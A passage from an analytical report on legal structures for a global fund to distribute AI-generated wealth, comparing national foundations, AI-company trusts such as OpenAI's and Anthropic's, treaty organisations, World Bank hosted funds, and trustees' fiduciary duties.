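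Gavi took longer to adopt the same form. It started in 2000 as an alliance without a single legal body of its own. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, hosted its secretariat, and a separate American charity raised money for it. Gavi brought these parts together in a Swiss foundation and became independent of UNICEF at the start of 2009. That June, Switzerland recognised it as an international institution, which gave it privileges that ordinary foundations lack. In the United States, Gavi has relied on tax-exempt status as a public charity.

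An AI fund could copy the foundation deed easily, but the privileges would be harder to get. Under the Swiss Host State Act, which took effect in 2008, an international institution has to meet three conditions:

- Its structure resembles that of an intergovernmental organisation.
- It does work that governments or intergovernmental organisations normally do.
- It has recognition in the international legal order, for example through a treaty, a resolution of an international organisation or a political declaration by a group of states.

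A fund run only by AI companies and academics would probably fail the first condition. Seats for governments and a supportive UN resolution might be enough, and would require much less than negotiating a treaty. The American privileges are more fragile, because the 1945 law also lets the president withdraw them by executive order.

### The OpenAI Foundation

An American charity holds the largest pool of AI wealth with a mission to benefit everyone. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, which made it one of the richest foundations in the world.

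The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares later if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Like the Windfall Clause, the warrant would provide more for the public if AI became extraordinarily profitable. But the Foundation's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, does not entitle anyone to a personal share. The Foundation first committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

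OpenAI's restructuring needed the cooperation of two state officials who oversee charitable assets: the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it said the nonprofit would stay in control.

The final terms let the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholder returns. A Foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state, and it must give notice of major governance changes. These protections are stronger than a charity could normally get by asking a company for them.

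The arrangement's weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The terms required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not, including the chair of the safety committee. If the company disputed what it owed under the warrant, most of the Foundation directors deciding whether to press the claim could still be directors of the company. The attorneys general could step in, but they answer to voters in two American states, where someone in Lagos has no vote.

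OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed for an offering but had not decided on the timing. A listing would give the Foundation's stake a daily market price and probably make the stake easier to sell.

### Anthropic's trust and its Public Benefit Fund

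Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the people who run the company but has no claim on its profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law with five voting trustees. It is meant to keep the company to its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, it said that the trustees hold no shares in the company. One of the five seats was empty in late October 2026.

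The trust's power comes from a single special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It also gets advance notice of certain major decisions. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

A trust can lose its board majority if its trustees are slow to fill vacant seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders, and the chief executive could break ties.

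The company's seven co-founders have a share of their own that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. They also use this share to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

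#### Who can change the trust?

The main dispute about the trust has been whether stockholders can override the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic described a safeguard under which very large majorities of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Three years later, loops found no such override in the company's charter. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of shareholders. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still not public in early October.

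With the share sale, employees other than the founders get a class of shares that can vote only on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust protects well against outside investors but less well against the people who already run the company. The filing also covers the loss of the trust's share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that share.

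Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to benefit humanity, but the public cannot enforce it. As Anthropic described the terms in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held large stakes for a long time. An international fund that borrowed this design would need to give the power of enforcement to someone who does not profit from the company.

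Investors accepted the arrangement. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, up from a sale price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Investors may have put up with the governance because they wanted the growth, but the sale is still evidence against the worry that no company could give an outside body real power over its board without losing investors.

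#### A fund inside the company

Anthropic's wealth for public purposes is in a separate vehicle, the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the fund in October 2026, with 5% of the company's shares. The fund might make large donations or directly pay particular groups of people, and the announcement mentions workers who lose out to AI as one example. Lichtenberg reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares. They would have been worth about $94 billion at the opening price in November.

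The board may also add another 2% of the shares to the stake for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the value reached at the previous step, a tenfold rise contains five steps, and the fund could end up with about 15% of the company.

But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving. However, the additions are at the board's discretion, and an owner can usually rewrite a subsidiary's rules, so no independent recipient can demand the shares or sue over how the fund spends its money. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is less generous in one respect, because it pays nothing extra until the share price has risen tenfold. But a separate charity holds that warrant as a right, under the oversight of two attorneys general.

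### Speed, enforcement and the risk of new laws

A fund can be set up quickly under national law. A special session of the UN General Assembly backed a global health fund in June 2001. The fund existed as a Swiss foundation by January 2002, and its board approved the first grants that April. Few treaties could have entered into force in that time. If AI profits arrived suddenly, speed might be the strongest practical reason to start with a national legal form.

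National law also makes duties enforceable. If a trustee steals from a Jersey trust, a court that has handled such cases before can order repayment. OpenAI's change of plan in 2025 suggests that a regulator can influence even a very powerful company when the law gives that regulator authority over charitable assets. A new international body would have to create its own courts and case law or borrow existing ones.

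The danger is that a single legislature can change the law that governs the fund. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a company's controlling owner. The bill passed in about five weeks and covered many deals already made. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Delaware has about a million people, and Guernsey, which could host a fund much larger than its own economy, has about 64,000, but people who live elsewhere can't vote for the lawmakers in either place.

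Founders can reduce this risk with a trust deed that lets the trustees move the trust to another country's law, although a hostile government could try to block the move or seize assets before they leave. The founders could also spread the fund across several countries, much as Gavi has a foundation in Switzerland and a borrowing company in England. No single parliament could then change the rules for all of the money, but the fund would pay for several sets of lawyers and auditors, and its boards might disagree.

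No legal form under national law can oblige a government to contribute, or give the fund rights against a state that has not agreed to them. The founders would need states to act together to achieve either. They could still start with a foundation or trust whose deed includes a power to transfer the assets to a treaty organisation with the same purpose, if states ever create one.

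## Treaty organisations and funds hosted by existing bodies

States acting together could create the fund by treaty or place it inside an existing body. A treaty gives the fund more independence but usually takes longer. A fund hosted by an existing body such as the World Bank can start sooner, but the host's policies and relations with governments affect it.

### What a treaty adds

In its *Reparation* opinion of April 1949, the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations is a legal person and can bring a claim against a state in its own name. The UN wanted compensation for the death of Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in the war between Israel and its neighbours, whom gunmen had killed in Jerusalem in September 1948. It was unclear whether an organisation, as opposed to a country, could bring such a claim. The UN Charter doesn't say outright that the UN is a legal person,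 but the court reasoned that the members must have meant it to be one, because they had given it tasks that it could not carry out without rights and duties of its own. Israel had not yet joined the UN, but the court held that fifty states, most of the world's states at the time, could create a body that non-members had to recognise too. Israel paid the compensation in 1950.

A treaty fund could use the same kind of right against a member that failed to pay money it had promised. The fund could not bring the claim before the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to contentious cases there, but the treaty could provide for arbitration instead.

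A fund created by only a dozen states could not be sure that other countries would recognise it as a legal person. The Arab Monetary Fund had this problem in England, because Britain was not a member, when it sued its former head there over alleged theft from the fund. In 1991 the House of Lords let the case go ahead, but only because the United Arab Emirates had made the fund a legal person under Emirati law. The founders of an AI fund would be wise to ask at least one member state to do the same.

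A treaty can also exempt the fund from tax in every member state, as the World Bank's founding articles do for the Bank, while a national foundation has to seek exemptions country by country. If the fund held the $488 billion from the Windfall Clause's worked case in shares that paid 2% a year in dividends, a 15% dividend tax would cost it about $1.5 billion a year.

The main advantage of a treaty for a long-lived fund is that no single parliament can rewrite it. Delaware can change its company law in five weeks, but a state that wants to change a treaty has to persuade the other members. This requirement also makes mistakes hard to correct. Amending the World Bank's articles takes 85% of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15%, can block any amendment.

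### The price in time, and the right to leave

After governments agree on the text of a treaty, each one has to ratify it, often by a vote in parliament, and the treaty takes effect only when enough have done so. The process can be slow. For the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, a UN working group first met in 2006, and governments adopted the text in June 2023. The treaty needed 60 ratifications and, according to allAfrica's *The BBNJ Agreement* (2026), took effect on 17 January 2026. It had 100 parties by September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Nigeria signed in May 2024 but completed its ratification only in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026). The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027.

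Founders can bring a treaty into force sooner by requiring fewer ratifications. A fund that began with five members would look less like it belonged to everyone, but others could join later. American membership would also be difficult, because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. However, Congress brought the country into the World Bank with an ordinary law in 1945.

Members can also leave. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice, owing roughly $260 million in dues. That same month President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 other international bodies. A treaty could forbid withdrawal, but many governments would then refuse to join.

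A member state's departure matters less to a fund with its own capital than to a body that depends on yearly dues, as long as the money stays. The founders should not assume it will, since the World Bank's articles provide for buying back the shares of a government that leaves. The AI fund's treaty should instead say that a departing state gets no money back, which seems fair if most of the money came from companies.

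### How a hosted fund works

The World Bank hosts more than two dozen pools of money that it calls financial intermediary funds. Suppose Norway wanted to give $100 million through a new one, partly to retrain Kenyan workers who had lost jobs to AI. The money would move like this:

1. The donors and the Bank agree on a governing document, and the Bank's directors approve the new fund.
2. Norway signs an agreement with the Bank and pays in. The Bank becomes the legal owner of the money but keeps it apart from its own.
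3. The Bank invests the money cautiously until someone needs it.
4. A separate governing board, usually with seats for donors and recipients, decides to pay for the Kenyan project.
5. On the board's instructions, the Bank transfers the money to an implementing agency, such as a UN body or a regional development bank.
6. The agency runs or supervises the project under its own rules and reports to the governing board.

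The World Bank is a "limited trustee" in this arrangement. Its standard terms give it only the duties listed in the agreement and exclude the general duties that trust law would otherwise impose. It has to keep proper accounts, invest as agreed and follow the board's instructions, but it does not have to judge whether a grant is sensible. If money for retraining workers in Nairobi is stolen, the implementing agency is responsible for recovering it. The Bank is sometimes the implementing agency too, and then it has to supervise the project in that role. Donors may overestimate how much protection they get from having the Bank as trustee.

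The founders of a hosted fund don't have to build a treasury or negotiate tax exemptions, and the fund can start quickly. In June 2022, the World Bank's directors approved the Pandemic Fund, which helps countries prepare for disease outbreaks, and it awarded its first grants in July 2023.

People can lose help when a fund's host stops dealing with their government. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the World Bank stopped payments from a trust fund it ran for Afghanistan's reconstruction. That December, the donors agreed to send $280 million from the fund to two UN agencies, which could deliver food and health care without paying the government. The money did reach people this way, but the change took four months and a special decision by the donors. An AI fund would do better to write an alternative route into its rules at the start.

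Hosting also suits money that will be spent soon, such as cash for two years of grants held in a World Bank trust account. Such an account is less suitable for capital meant to grow for fifty years, because it is invested cautiously, and cautious investments usually earn much less than shares over such a period.

### A reluctant host for loss and damage

In November 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for poor countries that suffer losses from climate change, such as homes destroyed by storms. The United States wanted the World Bank to host it. Many developing countries feared high fees, slow procedures and American influence, and preferred an independent institution.

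As a compromise, governments agreed in Dubai in 2023 to invite the World Bank to host the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage for four years, on conditions. The fund's own governing document would prevail where it differed from the Bank's policies. The fund's board would choose its executive director. All developing countries would be able to get money directly, including those, like Cuba, that are not members of the Bank. If the Bank did not accept the conditions, the governments would set up an independent body. The Bank accepted in June 2024.

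The board also has its own legal personality, unlike the boards of most funds hosted at the Bank. The Philippines, which the board chose as its host country, passed a law in August 2024 to recognise this. The board can therefore make contracts in its own name, including with the Bank. This would be valuable for an AI fund, because a board without legal personality cannot sue its trustee.

These protections took time to negotiate. The fund issued its first call for proposals, for $250 million, in November 2025, three years after governments agreed to create it. The United States had left the board that March. Setting up a hosted fund can therefore be slow, especially when the future recipients don't trust the host. But the four-year limit and the credible alternative gave developing countries bargaining power they would have lost under a permanent arrangement.

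### Two investment models in the Pacific

None of the hosted funds above is an endowment, but three small Pacific countries have endowments based on international agreements. Those agreements divided control in very different ways.

Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and few ways to earn money. In 1987 it signed a treaty with Australia, New Zealand and Britain that created the Tuvalu Trust Fund with about A$27 million, nearly all of it from the three donors. The treaty gave Tuvalu and the donors seats on the board, which Tuvalu's appointee chairs. Outside firms invest the money, and an advisory committee reports on the country's finances. Tuvalu's government can spend the fund's payouts freely, but neither it nor any donor can withdraw the capital on its own.

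By the early 2020s the Tuvalu Trust Fund was worth around A$200 million, compared with about A$75 million for the original capital adjusted for inflation. Some of the growth came from later contributions by Tuvalu and its donors rather than from investment returns. The fund grew over more than three decades while also making payments to the government's budget. It pays out only when its value exceeds the inflation-adjusted capital, and it paid nothing for several years after the 2008 financial crisis.

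The United States agreed to similar funds with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands in 2003, as part of the Compacts of Free Association, which govern its relations with both countries. Income from the trust funds would help replace American grants, which would end after twenty years. Both funds were nonprofit corporations in Washington, DC, and American appointees held the majority on the committees that ran them.

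American control did not guarantee good management. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in 2007 that the first contributions had sat in low-interest accounts for more than a year while the committees arranged for someone to invest them. In 2018 it reported that the committees had still not settled their rules for paying money out. It also simulated the funds' future under the existing rules and contributions:

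| Fund | Chance of at least one year with no payout, first decade after 2023 | The same, fourth decade |
|---|---|---|
| Micronesia | 41% | 92% |
| Marshall Islands | 15% | 56% |

The funds were small compared with the grants they were meant to replace, and a fall in the markets could wipe out the amount available for a year, so those results do not mean that the managers chose bad investments. In 2024 Congress renewed the grants for another twenty years and provided more than $1 billion in new money for the trust funds.

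The comparison slightly favours Tuvalu's arrangement, in which neither side could use the capital alone. But three countries are a small sample, and Tuvalu's fund was never meant to replace most foreign aid. An AI fund would also be thousands of times larger than Tuvalu's, and many more governments would want seats.

### The UN's Global Fund for AI

The official plan with the most similar name is a Global Fund for AI, which an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in September 2024. It is meant to help countries that can hardly use AI at all. Guterres set out ways to pay for it in a UN report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

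The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could help a group of countries move up from the lowest tier within two to four years. It would pay for basic computing power, training, datasets and national strategies. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

Its proposed structure is a hosted fund. An administrative agent would look after the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide decisions, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. Donations from governments and philanthropists would be the main source of money, and the report adds several other options:

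- **Transaction contributions.** Large technology platforms would volunteer 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Exchanges that trade digital assets could do something similar.
- **Development bank loans.** Banks would lend alongside the fund's grants, so that each donated dollar supported a larger project.
- **AI development bonds.** Investors would provide cash at once, and donors would repay them over many years. Gavi nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds.
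- **Debt swaps.** Creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

The transaction contribution would need either very broad participation or many years to raise $3 billion, because the platforms would have to apply the top rate to $6 trillion of transactions, or the bottom rate to $30 trillion. The report cites a charge on airline tickets as an encouraging precedent, but that charge had raised only a little over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, and passengers in countries such as France have to pay it.

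In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target for the Global Fund was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network. In late November a summit in Barbados called for more investment in AI capacity and for shared regional pools of chips. Xinhua's account, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), does not mention the Global Fund. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. The plan will therefore need a new sponsor.

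#### Why it is not a wealth fund

Even if governments fully funded it, the Global Fund for AI would not share out AI wealth as the Windfall Clause intends. Its income would be donations, which would not rise if AI companies became enormously profitable. It would have no corpus, because it would spend its money within a few years. The UN report recommends an exit strategy for closing the fund once it has met its goals, whereas a wealth fund should still exist for people born in 2080. Bonds also serve a different purpose from an endowment, because they let a fund spend future money now instead of saving present money for later.

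The scale is also smaller. Three billion dollars is about 37 cents per person worldwide, and less than a hundredth of the single payment in the worked case. It is enough to buy computers and train officials in a few dozen countries, but not to replace lost wages.

A wealth fund could still give part of its yearly income to a capacity-building fund, which would already have panels to judge AI projects. Putting the wealth fund's capital there as well would be a mistake, because a committee whose job is to spend quickly has little reason to protect it.

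### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments can create a treaty body for AI much faster than the High Seas Treaty suggests. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body with its seat in that city (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

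By contrast, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, began studying in 2019 whether to have an AI treaty and formed a drafting committee in 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The first signatures came in September 2024. The treaty puts legal duties on governments, which gave them more to negotiate.

The Shanghai organisation's founders seem to have moved quickly partly by postponing difficult decisions. A few weeks before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international AI bodies and agreements. They looked for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and gave the planned organisation one point out of five. Who would pay and who would decide were still undefined.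 A body that promotes cooperation can begin without settling these questions, but a fund meant to receive hundreds of billions of dollars cannot, because its contributors will ask about them first.

In November 2026, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the signed agreement, and preparations for full operations were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

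Any state may join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Guey and colleagues found that, unlike many Western-led bodies, its planned design had no test of political values. This openness would suit a fund for all of humanity. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa (Digital Policy Alert, *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed*, 2026). But Russia, Belarus and Serbia are the only European countries named among the first 29 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), and the United States has stayed out.

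American opposition goes beyond this organisation. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. Both were talking about controlling AI, not about a fund, but the same government seems very unlikely to ratify a treaty that sent American companies' profits abroad.

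A treaty fund that the United States had not joined could not demand money from the country where most leading AI companies are. It could still accept money that an American company had promised under a contract such as the Windfall Clause. But it would lack treaty protection for any assets it held in America, and the American government might try to stop the payments. This is probably the biggest practical objection to waiting for a treaty before setting up any fund.

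### Comparing the forms, and moving between them

Many successful institutions mix these forms. For example, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a Swiss foundation with the World Bank as its trustee.

| Form | Likely time to set up | Can it oblige governments to pay? | Who can change the rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National trust, foundation or company | Weeks to months | No | Its managers or a regulator, within limits, and one country's parliament | A hostile new law |
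| Hosted fund | About one to three years | Only those that sign a binding pledge | Its governing board, usually with the host's consent | Dependence on the host, and cautious investment |
| Treaty organisation | One year to more than twenty | Yes, if they join | Member states acting together | Important states may stay out or leave |
| Mixed form | Months for the first part, years for the rest | Only through the treaty or pledge part | Different bodies for different parts | Gaps and disputes over who is responsible |

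Starting under national law and seeking treaty status later is probably the most practical choice for a fund that has to be ready before the profits arrive. South Korea did this with the Global Green Growth Institute, which advises developing countries on growth that does less environmental damage. It began in June 2010 as a foundation under Korean law. Governments signed a treaty for it in June 2012, and it became an international organisation that October, after only three ratifications. The European Forest Institute, a research body that started as an association in Finland in 1993, took twelve years to make the same change. Both cases show that the legal step is possible, but neither body had a large pool of capital to transfer, so they don't show that governments would behave well with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

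An AI fund's founding deed could set conditions for transferring its assets to a treaty organisation. The treaty would have to preserve the fund's purpose, bar departing members from taking capital, and be ratified by states in several regions. Without such conditions, governments could use the negotiations to redirect the fund's money from people to their own treasuries. An outside court or arbitrator should decide whether the treaty meets the conditions, since the foundation's board might delay the transfer to keep its power.

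A fund that starts as a foundation might never become a treaty body. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has raised tens of billions of dollars as a foundation and is still one. Founders should therefore choose a first legal form they would be content to keep for decades. If they do create a treaty body, they could leave part of the corpus with the foundation until the new body has several years of audited accounts.

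## Fiduciary duties: what trustees owe and to whom

Whichever legal form the founders choose, a small number of people will control money that is meant for others. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, with loyalty and care. The managers of an AI fund would need at least four duties of this kind:

- **Loyalty.** They act for the beneficiaries or the purpose, not for themselves or whoever appointed them. A trustee who gives the fund's banking to a firm she partly owns usually breaches this duty, even if the fees are fair.
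- **Care.** They take the trouble that a sensible person would take with someone else's money, such as getting advice and spreading risk. A loss doesn't prove that they were careless.
- **Obedience to purpose.** They spend the money on what the founders specified, even if they later think of something better.
- **Fairness.** When beneficiaries' interests conflict, they consider every group, and favour one only for a reason connected with the fund's purpose.

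| | English or American trustee | Swiss foundation board member | Official of an international organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to | The beneficiaries, or a charity's purpose | The foundation and its purpose | The organisation, and no government |
| Care | Reasonable skill, and more from a professional | The diligence Swiss law expects of an agent | What the staff and financial rules require |
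| Obedience to | The trust deed | The foundation deed | The treaty and the governing bodies' decisions |
| Fairness | Between groups of beneficiaries | Wide discretion within the purpose | Equal treatment under the rules |
| Usual penalty for a breach | Repaying the loss personally | Removal, or damages paid to the foundation | Discipline or dismissal |

Trustees and international officials differ most in whom or what they must obey. A trustee follows the deed, and outsiders cannot add to it. An international official also has to follow the decisions of a governing body, whose members are usually governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any single government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. The ICSC's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023) extended the ban to any outside "person or entity", which would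 include an AI company.

Making trustees repay losses would not protect a fund of this size. A mistake that lost 1% of the $488 billion in the Windfall Clause's worked example would come to nearly $5 billion, which almost no trustee could repay. English trust deeds can also excuse trustees from repaying losses caused by negligence, though not by dishonesty. The power to remove a bad trustee quickly would probably be more useful.

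### How far may trustees give up returns?

Trustees sometimes want their investments to achieve something besides profit. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), an English court considered how far they may pursue such aims. The coal miners' pension scheme had ten trustees, half from the National Coal Board and half from the miners' union. The union's trustees, who included its president, Arthur Scargill, wanted the scheme to invest only in Britain and to avoid industries that competed with coal. The trustees deadlocked, and those from the Coal Board went to court.

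The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against the union's trustees. He held that when a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are "normally their financial interests" (quoted in Pensions Archive's *why do pension schemes invest?*, 2025). According to the case summary *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, he also found that the union's trustees were carrying out union policy, despite their assurances that they were thinking only of the beneficiaries. Many of those beneficiaries were pensioners and widows, who had little to gain from a larger coal industry.

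Megarry allowed a narrow exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults who condemned alcohol, for example, avoiding brewery shares might be in their interests even if it lowered returns. The exception would not cover a fund for eight billion people, because they have no such shared view.

Under this ruling, a trust that paid everyone a dividend would have to seek the best return for the risk it took. It could avoid a company whose accidents might ruin its investors, because the risk of loss is a financial reason. It probably could not accept lower returns to slow down AI development or to build factories in poor countries, unless its deed allowed this.

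But part of Megarry's reasoning fits such a fund badly. He thought even a large pension scheme was too small for its investments to noticeably affect the economy. A fund with hundreds of billions of dollars might well affect an industry, and anyone that industry harmed would also be a beneficiary. A court could still decide that the trust's duty to pay people dividends does not require it to protect them from every harm.

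Lawyers still argue about the ruling. *The shortform best interests duty* (2018) argues that a literal duty to act in beneficiaries' best interests is imprecise and unworkable. As of July 2026, the British government had not yet published its expected guidance on the subject, according to the LGPS Scheme Advisory Board's *Investment Committee report* (2026).

#### More freedom for charities

Charity trustees have more freedom because their duty is to advance a charitable purpose. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission*, the trustees of two family charities, the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement. The charities' main purposes were protecting the environment and relieving poverty. The policy might reduce their returns, so the trustees asked the High Court to approve it in advance.

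In April 2022 Mr Justice Michael Green held that the law does not impose an absolute ban on charities owning investments that conflict with their purposes, and that charities may exclude such investments. Trustees have to weigh the conflict, and any damage to the charity's reputation, against the likely financial loss. If they do this properly, a court will not criticise them merely because it would have chosen differently. But they need to be careful with purely moral exclusions because, as Penningtons' *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* points out, other people connected with the charity may disagree.

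Commentators differ on how much the case changed. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a Cambridge case note, finds that trustees have broader discretion than lawyers had understood. Shoosmiths' *Charity trustees' powers of investment* describes the case as a modern reading of a 30-year-old case about the Church of England's investments. American law makes a similar distinction between private trusts and charities. The model statute that most states follow for private trusts requires trustees to invest solely in the beneficiaries' interests, while the model statute for charities requires managers to consider the charity's purposes.

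A charitable AI fund for relieving poverty could use *Butler-Sloss* to avoid investing in lenders that trap poor people in debt. If the exclusion cost 0.5% a year on $488 billion, poor people would lose about $2.4 billion a year in help, so the trustees would need good evidence that the lenders did serious damage. Founders who also want trustees to be able to favour safer AI developers should include reducing the risks of AI among the fund's purposes.

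### Who answers for the UN's pension money?

The United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund (UNJSPF) is an example of an international organisation that invests for particular people. It covers staff of the UN and 24 other bodies, including the International Seabed Authority. It held $107.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Letter 2026* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General has the fiduciary duty for the investments of the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund (UNJSPF). Under UNJSPF's *Regulations, Rules and Pension Adjustment System* (2025), he decides how to invest the money after consulting a nine-member committee and considering suggestions from the Pension Board. In practice, he delegates this power to a full-time Representative, who delegates individual decisions to a Chief Investment Officer. The UN Secretary-General's *Proposed terms of reference for the representative of the Secretary-General*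 (2014) list the General Assembly's four investment criteria: safety, profitability, liquidity and convertibility into other currencies.

The regulations require the UN to hold the assets separately from its own, on behalf of staff and pensioners. However, the Pension Board's ethics policy, as printed in the 2025 rules, also describes a duty to the member organisations. These are the employers, which pay in 15.8% of pensionable salary while staff pay 7.9%, so the employers would gain if contributions fell. A Board member who owes loyalty to both employers and pensioners can defend many compromises between them. An AI fund should not require its trustees to be loyal to the companies or governments that pay into it.

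#### Where a pensioner can complain

A retired translator in Geneva who thinks the UN pension fund has miscalculated her pension can ask for a review, then appeal to the Pension Board's Standing Committee, and then to the UN Appeals Tribunal. The Tribunal requires people to follow this order. In *Richards v. United Nations Joint Staff Pension Board* (2020), it refused to hear a Board member whom the Board had suspended for allegedly leaking information over WhatsApp, because he had skipped the earlier steps.

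In *Recent Jurisprudence of the United Nations Appeals Tribunal*, Irving (2025) concludes that the tribunal usually defers to the UN pension fund. But it requires the fund to show care and good faith in all pension decisions. When the fund stopped calculating pensions in local currency for people in Slovakia, the tribunal accepted the change but gave the pensioner who complained six months' notice instead of three.

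If the translator thinks the fund is investing badly, she has no obvious place to bring a legal claim. The tribunal hears appeals against the Board's decisions, but the Board only advises on investments. Auditors and the General Assembly can criticise the Secretary-General, but they do not rule on claims like hers.

This gap would be more serious in an AI fund. A formula sets UN pensions, and member organisations must make up any shortfall in the assets. People who depended on an AI fund would probably have no such guarantee, so poor investment would reduce what they received.

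The UN fund doesn't let pensioners sue over investments, yet it earned 4.2% a year above inflation over the 15 years to 2025, against a target of 3.5%. Shares generally did well in those years, so the result is weak evidence that the duty doesn't need court enforcement.

### Are public bodies fiduciaries of humanity?

Officials might owe a duty to humanity even if no deed or treaty creates one. Criddle and Fox-Decent, in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), argue that states already have duties of this kind under international law. Their argument runs roughly like this:

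1. People who hold discretionary power over others' important interests are in a fiduciary position if those others cannot control how they use it.
2. Governments hold such power over everyone under their authority.
3. People are moral equals, so nobody may simply impose their will on someone else.
4. Public power is therefore legitimate only when officials use it on behalf of the people subject to it.
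5. States hold their territory and powers under a shared international system that has to be justifiable to everyone, so they also owe something to outsiders.

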